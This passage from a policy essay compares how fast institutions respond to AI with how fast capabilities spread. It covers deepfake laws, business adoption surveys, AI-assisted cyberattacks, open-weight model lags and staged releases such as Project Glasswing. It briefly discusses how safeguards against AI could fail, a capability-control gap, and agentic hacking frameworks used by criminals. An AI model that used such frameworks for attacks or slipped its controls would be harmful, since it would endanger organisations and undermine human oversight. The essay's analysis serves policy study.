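The list of media releases is a better guide. Four fall within the 700 days: HunyuanVideo, GPT-4o's image generation, Veo 3 and Grok's photo editing. Only two of these, HunyuanVideo and Grok, are relevant generations, because the forged receipts made possible by GPT-4o and the synchronised speech in Veo 3 have little to do with sexual deepfakes.

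Only one of those two exposed a gap in the law's wording, because the Act covers sexual videos made with HunyuanVideo but probably not Grok's many pictures of women in bikinis. AI advanced by 5.4, 4, 2 or 1 steps during the same 700 days, depending on what one counts.

### Changing the dates and the cases

The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of measure. All the rows below describe the same law.

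| From | To | Days | Software doublings | Media releases | Releases relevant to sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in-depth article, December 2017 | Removal duty, May 2026 | 3,081 | 15.7 | 7 | 3 |
| First in-depth article, December 2017 | Criminal ban, May 2025 | 2,716 | 13.9 | 5 | 2 |
| Bill introduced, June 2024 | Removal duty, May 2026 | 700 | 5.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bill reintroduced, January 2025 | Removal duty, May 2026 | 488 | 3.8 | 3 | 1 |
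| Bill introduced, June 2024 | Criminal ban, May 2025 | 335 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows use METR's slower long-run doubling time of 196 days because the 130-day trend begins in 2023. They also undercount media releases because the list starts in August 2022, which leaves out the easy-to-use face-swapping program of January 2018.

The table can be used to criticize Congress (first row) or defend it (last row). The first row is the fair test of the argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because that argument depends on institutions learning from a harm once it is visible. Years in which nobody managed to write a workable bill count against the argument just as much as months in committee. But the software measure fits deepfakes badly. The first row's nearly 16 doublings would be a more than 50,000-fold increase, and deepfakes have not become 50,000 times more harmful.

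The average also depends heavily on which cases are included. The median of the eight software ratios is 3.6. Adding three fast responses (New York's school ban on ChatGPT, South Korea's 2024 amendment and Britain's offence of creating intimate deepfakes) lowers it to 2.0. Adding three unfinished responses instead (the NO FAKES Act, the federal rule on AI evidence and reliable labels on platforms) raises it to 5.4, since each had already taken more than 700 days.

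### What a ratio above one proves

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how safeguards against AI could fail, stated the pacing problem as an inequality:

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the typical time between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and τ_response is the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. The inequality holds exactly when the ratio is above one.

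They warn that this does not show that safeguards are failing, or even falling further behind. Existing restrictions may already cover the change. For example, the FCC's ruling applies to any AI-generated voice, including ones far better than the one used in New Hampshire. Developers can also postpone deployment until a response is ready, much as Anthropic did by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview.

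What matters more to Sienicki and Sienicki is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but whether it is dangerous can't be judged only from whether it is widening.

When institutions take longer to respond than the time between AI generations (a ratio above one), the gap may or may not widen, depending on how they organise their work. Suppose a new generation arrives every 12 months and each response takes 30 months, a ratio of 2.5.

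- **Several responses at once.** A parliament that starts work on every generation as it appears is always two or three generations behind, but never more.
- **One response at a time, aimed at the newest models.** The parliament is up to five generations behind just before it finishes a law, then recovers to two or three.
- **One response at a time, taking every generation in order.** The backlog grows without limit. After ten years, ten generations have arrived and the parliament has dealt with four.

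Few legislatures work in the third way, since a new bill on deepfakes would normally cover current tools, not those of five years earlier. Legislatures are therefore more likely to be always late than to have a growing backlog.

Even so, a lag that is constant on one scale can grow on another. Suppose that safeguards always suit models two doublings behind the best. When the best models can complete 4-hour tasks, the safeguards suit models that can complete 1-hour tasks, a difference of 3 hours. When the best reach 40 hours, the difference is 30 hours, though the lag is still two doublings. Sienicki and Sienicki say that no agreed scale exists for either capability or control, and that rescaling both to a range from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They therefore use the equation to organise questions and do not calculate G.

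A single score could also hide a serious gap in protection. In early 2026, American law already punished people who published sexual deepfakes, but it did not yet require platforms to remove them. Averaging the two would have shown moderate protection, even though a victim had very little if an anonymous account posted the deepfake.

A ratio below one does not guarantee safety either. The ratio means little unless we also know how long a response stays useful. If each generation needs its own response, the ratio equals the share of time people are unprotected. In the earlier detector example, the platform takes 13 weeks and two days to replace its detector and faces a new generator every 35 weeks. The ratio is 0.38, so new fakes get through 38% of the time. If a single response also covers all later generations, people are unprotected only once, for as long as that response takes, and the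 ratio no longer matters.

Counting capability generations also leaves out how fast a harm accumulates. X restricted Grok 11 days after the Reuters report, less than a tenth of the software doubling time, but by then Grok had posted well over a million sexualised images.

### Is capability the wrong clock?

All these ratios assume that AI's effects follow its capabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it, and they divide the process into stages:

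1. **Invention** produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation** turns the methods into products.
3. **Adoption** is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product.
4. **Diffusion** is the spread of that use through the economy.

Each stage can move only so fast, and most of the effects come in the last one. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little until they rearranged the factory to suit it. On this view, a chart of time horizons tracks only the first stage, and institutions have until the last to adapt. Slow change is only Narayanan and Kapoor's median forecast, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

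Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. After the fast progress of 2026, they still think human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

They still want institutions to adapt. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they want society to become more resilient rather than rely on keeping such models out of the wrong hands.

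### What the adoption data show

American surveys support the claim that organisations change more slowly than models. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the Census Bureau's business survey, which began asking about AI in September 2023, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts it up to October 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) covers who pays for AI.

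| Source | What counts as using AI | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabarrok, September 2023 | Used it in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | 3.7% |
| Tabarrok, late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| Tabarrok, from November 2025 | Used it in any business function | About 18% |
| Willison, October 2026 | The same, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Willison, October 2026 | The same, firms with 20 to 49 employees | 23.8% |
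| FRED Blog, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Actively use it, according to an executive | 69% |

The shares differ largely because they measure different things. A company that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions counts in the FRED figure even if nobody used them in the past two weeks. That figure also seems to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not representative of American businesses. The jump from 10% to 18% came from broadening the question, so it is not evidence of sudden growth.

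The first two rows use the same question, so we can estimate a doubling time from them. Adoption grew 2.7-fold in a little over two years, which means it doubled about every year and a half. The software time horizon doubles roughly four times as fast.

The difference matters for laws about what organisations do with AI. The EU postponed its duties for hiring software by 16 months. In that time, the software horizon doubles almost four times, at 130 days per doubling, but business adoption doubles less than once, so the delay looks much less serious when judged by adoption. However, this comparison applies American data to a European law, and the share of businesses using AI cannot double again once it passes 50%.

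The reported effects of AI have changed even less than its use. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 94.6% reported no change in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7% reported none two years later. The rest reported increases and decreases in almost equal numbers. Software time horizons doubled five or six times between the two surveys.

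Yotzov and colleagues found much the same. More than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

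These surveys may miss some effects. They count firms rather than jobs, so a large employer that cuts thousands of jobs counts for little against many small ones that cut none. A manager who stops hiring graduates might also report no change. But if AI's effects on work had grown as fast as time horizons, the second Census survey should have shown some sign of it.

### Misuse does not wait for organisations

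A criminal doesn't have to persuade a legal department or retrain a workforce, so misuse is the obvious place to test the adoption argument.

Hacking also seemed to support the argument at first, but less so by September 2026. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, while attacks had not risen comparably.

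In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes what the agency had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools, learn from each failure and try again. Developers had built these programs for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack its own systems. Criminals paired them with cheap open models or with models accessed through illegal resellers.

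The attacks and weaknesses the agency found were of known kinds, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But AI has made searching for weaknesses much faster, so a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. Organisations that take six months to fix such problems usually escaped harm before, but they can no longer rely on that.

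This is a problem for the adoption argument, because defence does depend on organisations. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. A hacker can run an AI agent on a stranger's network and accept that it may break something, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network. So the slow organisational change that Kapoor and colleagues describe delays both AI's disruption of ordinary work and protection against attackers who don't face the same obstacle.

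Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to a national commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports fewer than 200 breaches a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. The 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, which exclude financial and telecommunications firms, already exceeded the 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

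AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for AI hacking capability implies growth of about 16% a month, so a fivefold rise within weeks does not look like the result of steadily improving skill. If AI did cause the rise, the trigger was probably the arrival of a convenient tool or a cheap enough model.

### What the autumn figures do not show

Neither country's evidence shows how much of the rise AI caused. The British agency gave no count of attacks before and after September. It also said the frameworks are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, so investigators may recognise AI-assisted attacks more easily than others. And an attacker who would have broken in anyway may now use AI because it is cheaper.

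The Japanese figures count reports, which companies make when they discover a breach, so some of October's reports may concern earlier attacks that firms found because the news prompted them to look. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI.

One attack can also produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service that other businesses use to distribute information. The attack led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, more than the number of reports the commission had received between April and mid-October. The same article cites a private survey that counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at companies that provide such services. Before the autumn, breaches at these providers had stayed below ten a month. Attackers may have learned to target companies that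 hold many other companies' data, which would multiply reports even if the number of attacks hardly changed.

Better evidence would be a dataset that lists each attack once, with the date it began and whether investigators found traces of an AI framework. Until someone publishes one, the figures support only the narrower claim that attackers adopted AI tools within months, while most businesses were still reporting no effect from AI.

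Britain's NCSC sounded more alarmed in December. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation. If those models begin to find weaknesses that good practice wouldn't have fixed, capability will predict hacking better than it did in the autumn.

### Which clock fits which harm

| Harm | Best clock | Reason |
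|---|---|---|
| Job losses, unfair hiring or lending | Adoption by organisations | An employer or bank has to change how it works first |
| Invented citations, cheating on essays | Adoption by individuals | A lawyer or student can start before anyone has written a policy |
| Sexual deepfakes, cloned voices | Media releases relevant to that abuse | Ease and access matter as much as quality |
| Fakes that get past a detector | Every new generator | Even one that enables no new abuse may lack the old traces |
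| Hacking | Hacking time horizon and the arrival of cheap tools | Attackers need skill, but also a convenient way to use it |
| Dangers from AI that speeds up AI research | Software time horizon | The work resembles the test tasks and takes place inside AI companies |

The software time horizon suits the last row best, although even there it may overstate how fast capabilities grow. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

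A harm can also depend at first on how fast organisations adopt AI, and later on how fast suppliers update it. Slow adoption gives regulators the most time before an employer first uses AI to sort job applications. But once a thousand employers rent the same hiring program, its maker can replace the underlying model overnight without any of them having to reorganise, and applicants are exposed to each new model as soon as it is installed.

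## How much time does gradual release buy?

Institutions can sometimes act before a harm occurs. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model that was expensive to train, and months pass before anyone can download an equivalent. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use this interval, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

### Why the buffer exists

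Toner distinguishes training the best model of the day, which gets more expensive as companies use more computing power, from matching a fixed level of capability. Matching gets cheaper over time because later developers have better methods and chips and can train on the answers of existing models. If the cost of reaching a given level fell by two thirds each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million to match after two years and $1.2 million after four.

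Running costs also fall. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. An attempt with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, got as far for about $46.

Misuse requires a fixed level of capability, since someone who wants to break into a power company needs only a model good enough for the job. Toner therefore doubts that governments can keep such models scarce forever. She compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium.

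The buffer runs from a clear forecast of a capability, made before any model has it, until the capability is widely available. (The *Helen Toner* episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* starts it later, when a model first demonstrates the capability.) Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Forecasters can lengthen it by giving a clear warning earlier. For example, AI companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner thought those tests had already given a clear enough warning about AI that helps novices make known pathogens, so preparation should begin.

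Much of that preparation needs no AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

She also warns that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without any new release. She applies the idea only to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

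### The buffer as a sum

An institution is ready in time if

W + R + L > T

where W is the warning before the first capable model exists, R is the period in which its developer restricts access, L is the open-weight lag and T is the response time. Here the response time starts when the institution could first have begun work, since there may not be any harm yet.

Suppose that forecasters give three months' warning, the developer restricts access for two months, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after that. An institution that starts work at the warning has nine months, so if it needs eight, it finishes with a month to spare. If it waits until the closed model goes on general sale, it has only four months and finishes four months late.

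The sum can overstate what a developer achieves by restricting access. Rival companies keep working while the model is private, so their open-weight equivalent may arrive on the same date regardless. In that case, each month added to R shortens L by a month, and the total stays the same. The restriction still keeps the model itself away from criminals in the meantime. Restricting access lengthens the buffer only if rivals needed access to catch up, for instance to train on the model's answers.

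### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the easiest term to measure, and there are several estimates:

- Epoch AI's index of general ability gave an average of three months in October 2025, according to Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*.
- The same index gave four months for the period from January to May 2026, as Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported.
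- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.
- For hacking, AISI measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.
- Also for hacking, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave six to seven months that October.
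- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model was 93 days, or about three months, behind on 3 December 2026.
- On private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, open models were eight to ten months behind in the first half of 2026. On public ones the lag was only four to six.

Part of the variation in the lag comes from when people measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the top of Raschka's comparison. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, the model matched the score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. If a new open model came out every 60 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 124 days and average 94.

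The average lag between closed and open models is a better guide for planning than the lag on release day, because nobody knows in advance which capability level will turn out to be dangerous. When a new open model matches a recent closed model, it also passes all the levels between the previous open model and that closed model, and closed models reached those lower levels earlier. The lag on release day is the worst case because it applies only to the highest level reached, where the lag is shortest.

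Lags also differ between skills. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind on general ability at its release. But in a joint British and American test of hacking, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The measured lag in hacking also depends on the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a long, multi-step attack, though it considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still well below the strongest closed models.

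The gap between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores more than it improves the model's other work. If so, public benchmarks make open models look closer than they are. Private benchmarks may make them look further behind than they are, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

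SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that each benchmark is informative only for a limited period, so measuring the lag with one fixed set over several years gives misleading results. For instance, once every model scores near 100%, the lag seems to disappear.

All of these figures describe closed models that open ones have already matched. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open model, released in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's model, released in June. That lag of about five months is within the range AISI gave in July.

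Whether a model is "widely available" also depends on who wants to use it. The strongest open-weight models need expensive servers, which a criminal group can rent but a teenager may not. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within about a year. The buffer may therefore be several months longer for casual abuse at home than for organised crime.

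### Which responses fit?

The next table compares five response times with two open-weight lags, assuming no advance warning and no period of restricted access. The shorter lag is Epoch AI's four-month average (120 days), and the longer is the top of AISI's range for hacking (210 days). A negative number is a shortfall.

| Response | Days needed | Days to spare, 120-day lag | Days to spare, 210-day lag |
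|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, retrained and installed | 93 | 27 | 117 |
| Security patch, installed within a month | 120 | 0 | 90 |
| Security patch, installed after six months | 270 | −150 | −60 |
| American Bar Association's guidance | 607 | −487 | −397 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | 700 | −580 | −490 |

The patch rows assume that the software's maker takes 90 days to write a fix, which is the time many security researchers allow before they publish a flaw. The remaining time depends on how quickly the customer installs the fix. A company that installs updates within a month is just in time even with the shorter lag, while an organisation that takes six months is late even with the longer one.

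The detector row uses the earlier example of a platform that takes 13 weeks and two days to replace its detector. The developer needs actual fakes to train on, so early access to the generator would help a great deal, while advance warning alone helps little. The lag estimates come mostly from text and programming and may not hold for video. OpenAI demonstrated Sora ten months before the public could use it, and Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo in the same month as Sora's public launch. If the two models were roughly comparable, nearly all of that ten-month buffer came from restricted access and almost none from the open-weight lag.

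For the responses in the last two rows to be ready in time, warning and restricted access would have to provide another 13 to 16 months for the lawyers' guidance and 16 to 19 months for the statute. The statute's figure counts only from the day senators introduced the bill. Counting from the first in-depth article about sexual deepfakes, Congress would have needed about eight years' notice.

Some legal responses fit within even a four-month lag. South Korea's 2024 amendment on deepfakes took about seven weeks from the press reports, and the FCC ruled on cloned voices in 18 days. Both built on laws already in force. Four months is therefore enough time for institutions to extend an existing rule, but most would need much longer to write a new one.

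### GPT-2: nine months in 2019

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full version on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

The real delay was shorter, because on 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That was 189 days after the announcement, close to the six-month lead OpenAI had estimated. Anyone who wanted a model of that size could then get one, so holding back the original for another 75 days gained very little.

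OpenAI used the time to work with four outside groups, which studied questions such as how believable people found the model's text and whether extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. It also built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the full model. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This work had little effect on institutions. When ChatGPT came out more than three and a half years after the GPT-2 announcement, New York City's schools had no policy for it, so they blocked it. The bar had no guidance on AI-written briefs. OpenAI's next public detector, released in January 2023, caught only 26% of AI-written text, and the company withdrew it that July. Schools and lawyers had years of warning that computers could write fluent text, but the people who set their rules didn't treat GPT-2 as a reason to start writing rules for AI.

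### Claude Mythos Preview: a harder test

GPT-2 was fairly harmless, so delaying its release could not show whether a delay protects anyone. Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because it could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, but offered it to defenders through Project Glasswing. The members included large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and organisations that maintain widely used software, such as the Linux Foundation.

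| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which AISI says made a similar jump in hacking ability | 16 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3, a new open-weight model from Z.ai | 163 |
| 29 September | Anthropic says that similarly capable models "have now arrived" | 175 |
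| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

The buffer lasted about five to seven months, depending on which open model counts as the first equivalent. Anthropic's researchers chose GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Lee and Barry estimated in October that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's first appearance in August gives January or February, when closed models were weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the safer choice for the first equivalent, because AISI found it comparable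 to a later Anthropic model.

Anthropic's restriction probably accounts for only part of this time. Z.ai and Moonshot would have kept improving their models whatever Anthropic did with its own. GPT-5.5 was on sale after 16 days, although only as a hosted model. Glasswing's main benefit was that defenders used the model for months before criminals had anything similar without safeguards.

They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found by then were still unpatched. To fix 10,000 flaws by 17 September, the maintainers of the affected programs would together have had to fix about 61 a day. They did speed up, and security fixes had reached a record rate by September.

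### The patching window

A software fix protects users only after they install it. Publishing the fix can put those who haven't installed it yet in more danger, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. The patching window is the time between the fix becoming public and users installing it.

AI makes this window more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in a web browser whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This is easier than discovering the flaws, so an attacker doesn't need a model as good as the one that found them. For a published flaw, the buffer can therefore end well before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview.

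Project Glasswing helped some organisations more than others. A company that updates its software automatically received thousands of repairs, many of them before attackers knew about the flaws. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment first received the same repairs, but also a long list of newly public weaknesses to fix. Disclosure was still justified, because other models would have found many of the flaws within months. But installing repairs needs as much attention as finding flaws, and early access to a better model does little to speed up installation.

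### Does exposure start work that would not otherwise begin?

Supporters of open release argue that extra time doesn't help if nobody uses it, and that institutions act only when a threat is real. South Korea's response to sexual deepfakes supports this argument, since the country closed the gap in its law only after a scandal. The response to GPT-2 does too, because schools and lawyers ignored the capability when OpenAI described it publicly, then reacted within weeks or months once millions of people had it.

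In April, Nathan Lambert called the open-weight lag a blessing. He revisited that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. His best guess is that the pressure brought more people and money into repairing the internet's software, and he interprets reports that emergency responders are strained as "the system working".

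Strain on responders is ambiguous evidence, though, because they would be just as busy if attackers were winning. Comparing how quickly organisations fix known flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them would settle the matter, but such figures are hard to get, so Lambert offers a guess.

The order of events also weakens the argument in this case. The Five Eyes' warning and much of the record patching came before GLM-5.3's weights were available. A closed model that a few partners could test was enough to start the work. The difference from GPT-2 is probably that software companies already employ people to fix flaws, and Glasswing gave them specific flaws to fix. In 2019, OpenAI could give schools only a general warning that machines would write essays. Institutions that already have a team and a definite task may need only a demonstration, while others may do nothing until the harm arrives.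 For the second group, exposure through a hosted model has the advantage that the developer can still withdraw it.

Open models also help defenders, who can run them privately and adapt them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in the article replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points can be true, because Hugging Face is an AI company whose staff can use such a model at short notice.

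### Do later releases leave less time?

The lag figures don't clearly support critics' argument that each step of a gradual release leaves less time than the one before. The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and July 2026, and AISI says it has broadly held steady since. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, and the gap on private benchmarks has been growing since early 2025.

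Mozilla's figures suggest instead that open models are catching up. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is then 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would close the gap in about 11 months. But METR's doubling time for leading models since 2023 is about 4.3 months, and at that rate catching up would take years. The estimate depends too heavily on how one fits the trend to be a sound basis for planning.

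The stronger version of the argument concerns the time between generations. If every buffer lasts seven months and a dangerous new generation arrives once a year, institutions deal with one buffer at a time. If generations arrive every three months, two or three buffers overlap, and the same security teams, regulators and legislators have to prepare for all of them. A team that handles one generation at a time would then build up a backlog, even though each buffer still lasts seven months.

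Chinese developers have begun to stage open releases. Z.ai at first withheld GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly done so, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published the weights in November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company also removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI's results suggest that the model kept a great deal of hacking ability despite this precaution.

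Moonshot's pause lasted about two weeks. That is long enough for a developer to find some faults while it can still correct them, but less time than the FCC took for even its quick ruling on cloned voices. Once the weights are public, the developer can apply what it learns only to its next model.

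## Can institutions be made faster, or releases slower?

Moonshot's two-week pause was too short for almost any institution to respond. Governments can narrow the gap by responding faster or by making developers wait longer. Faster responses risk mistakes and weaker scrutiny, while longer waits postpone benefits and are hard to enforce.

### Six ways to save time

Adaptive regulation means writing rules that can change with the technology they govern. Its main tools save time at different points on the five-date scale.

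| Device | Interval it can shorten | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated rule-making | Proposed to adopted | A regulator writes the rule without a new vote in the legislature |
| Duties triggered by measured capability | Harm visible to in force | The duty already exists and applies once a model passes a test |
| Scheduled review or expiry | Harm visible to proposed | A fixed date makes legislators return to the subject |
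| Sandboxes | Harm visible to proposed | Officials study a product while it has few users |
| Standing technical staff | Harm visible to proposed; in force to first enforcement | Experts can test a model without first being hired and trained |
| AI in official work | Proposed to adopted | Software sorts public comments and helps with drafts |

Delegating decisions to regulators or ministers has the best record of speeding institutions up. The FCC took 18 days to apply a 1991 law to cloned voices, and China's regulator turned its draft on generative AI into a final rule in three months. But delegation can also cause delay. The British Parliament let ministers decide when the offence of creating intimate deepfakes would take effect, and they took 232 days to bring it into force. Courts can also set aside a regulator's interpretation of a law more easily than the law itself.

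Safeguards triggered by a model's capabilities can take effect on the day it is released. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 at its release, because the company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Its policy already set out the safeguards, so no new rule was needed. But capabilities are hard to measure. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a legal limit of 24 hours would have left the company and its regulator arguing over whether the model had passed it. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is easier to measure, but their thresholds did not cover DeepSeek's R1.

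The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, since a law lapses if they do nothing, but legislators can miss the deadline and let a law they want to keep lapse. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it.

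Utah opened an AI policy office in July 2024 that can relax penalties for a company while officials study its product. The office chose mental-health chatbots as its first subject, and the governor signed a law on them in March 2025. The EU's regulatory sandboxes have been slower, because member states now have until August 2027 to set them up. Ojanen and colleagues question the EU's reliance on sandboxes, because the European experts they surveyed thought enforcement mattered more.

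Britain's AISI already had hacking tests when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, so it could measure their jump in hacking ability. Such teams are vulnerable to politics. The American equivalent lost its first director in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. A bill described by Rep. Whitesides's office would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help. That would reduce observational lag, but someone would still have to act on the findings.

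The British government reported in May 2025 that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into nearly the same themes as human staff. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report prepared with the help of AI after a reader found invented references and a made-up court quotation. Checking AI's work therefore uses up some of the time it saves officials, as it does for lawyers.

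The *Great American AI Act*, a draft released by two members of Congress in June 2026, combined several of these devices. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and blocked state laws on developing AI models, but only for three years.

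Of these devices, only capability triggers directly shorten the grace period between a rule's adoption and its taking effect. For the AI Act's high-risk duties, that period makes up more than half of the time since the Commission proposed the Act.

### Start earlier or enforce faster?

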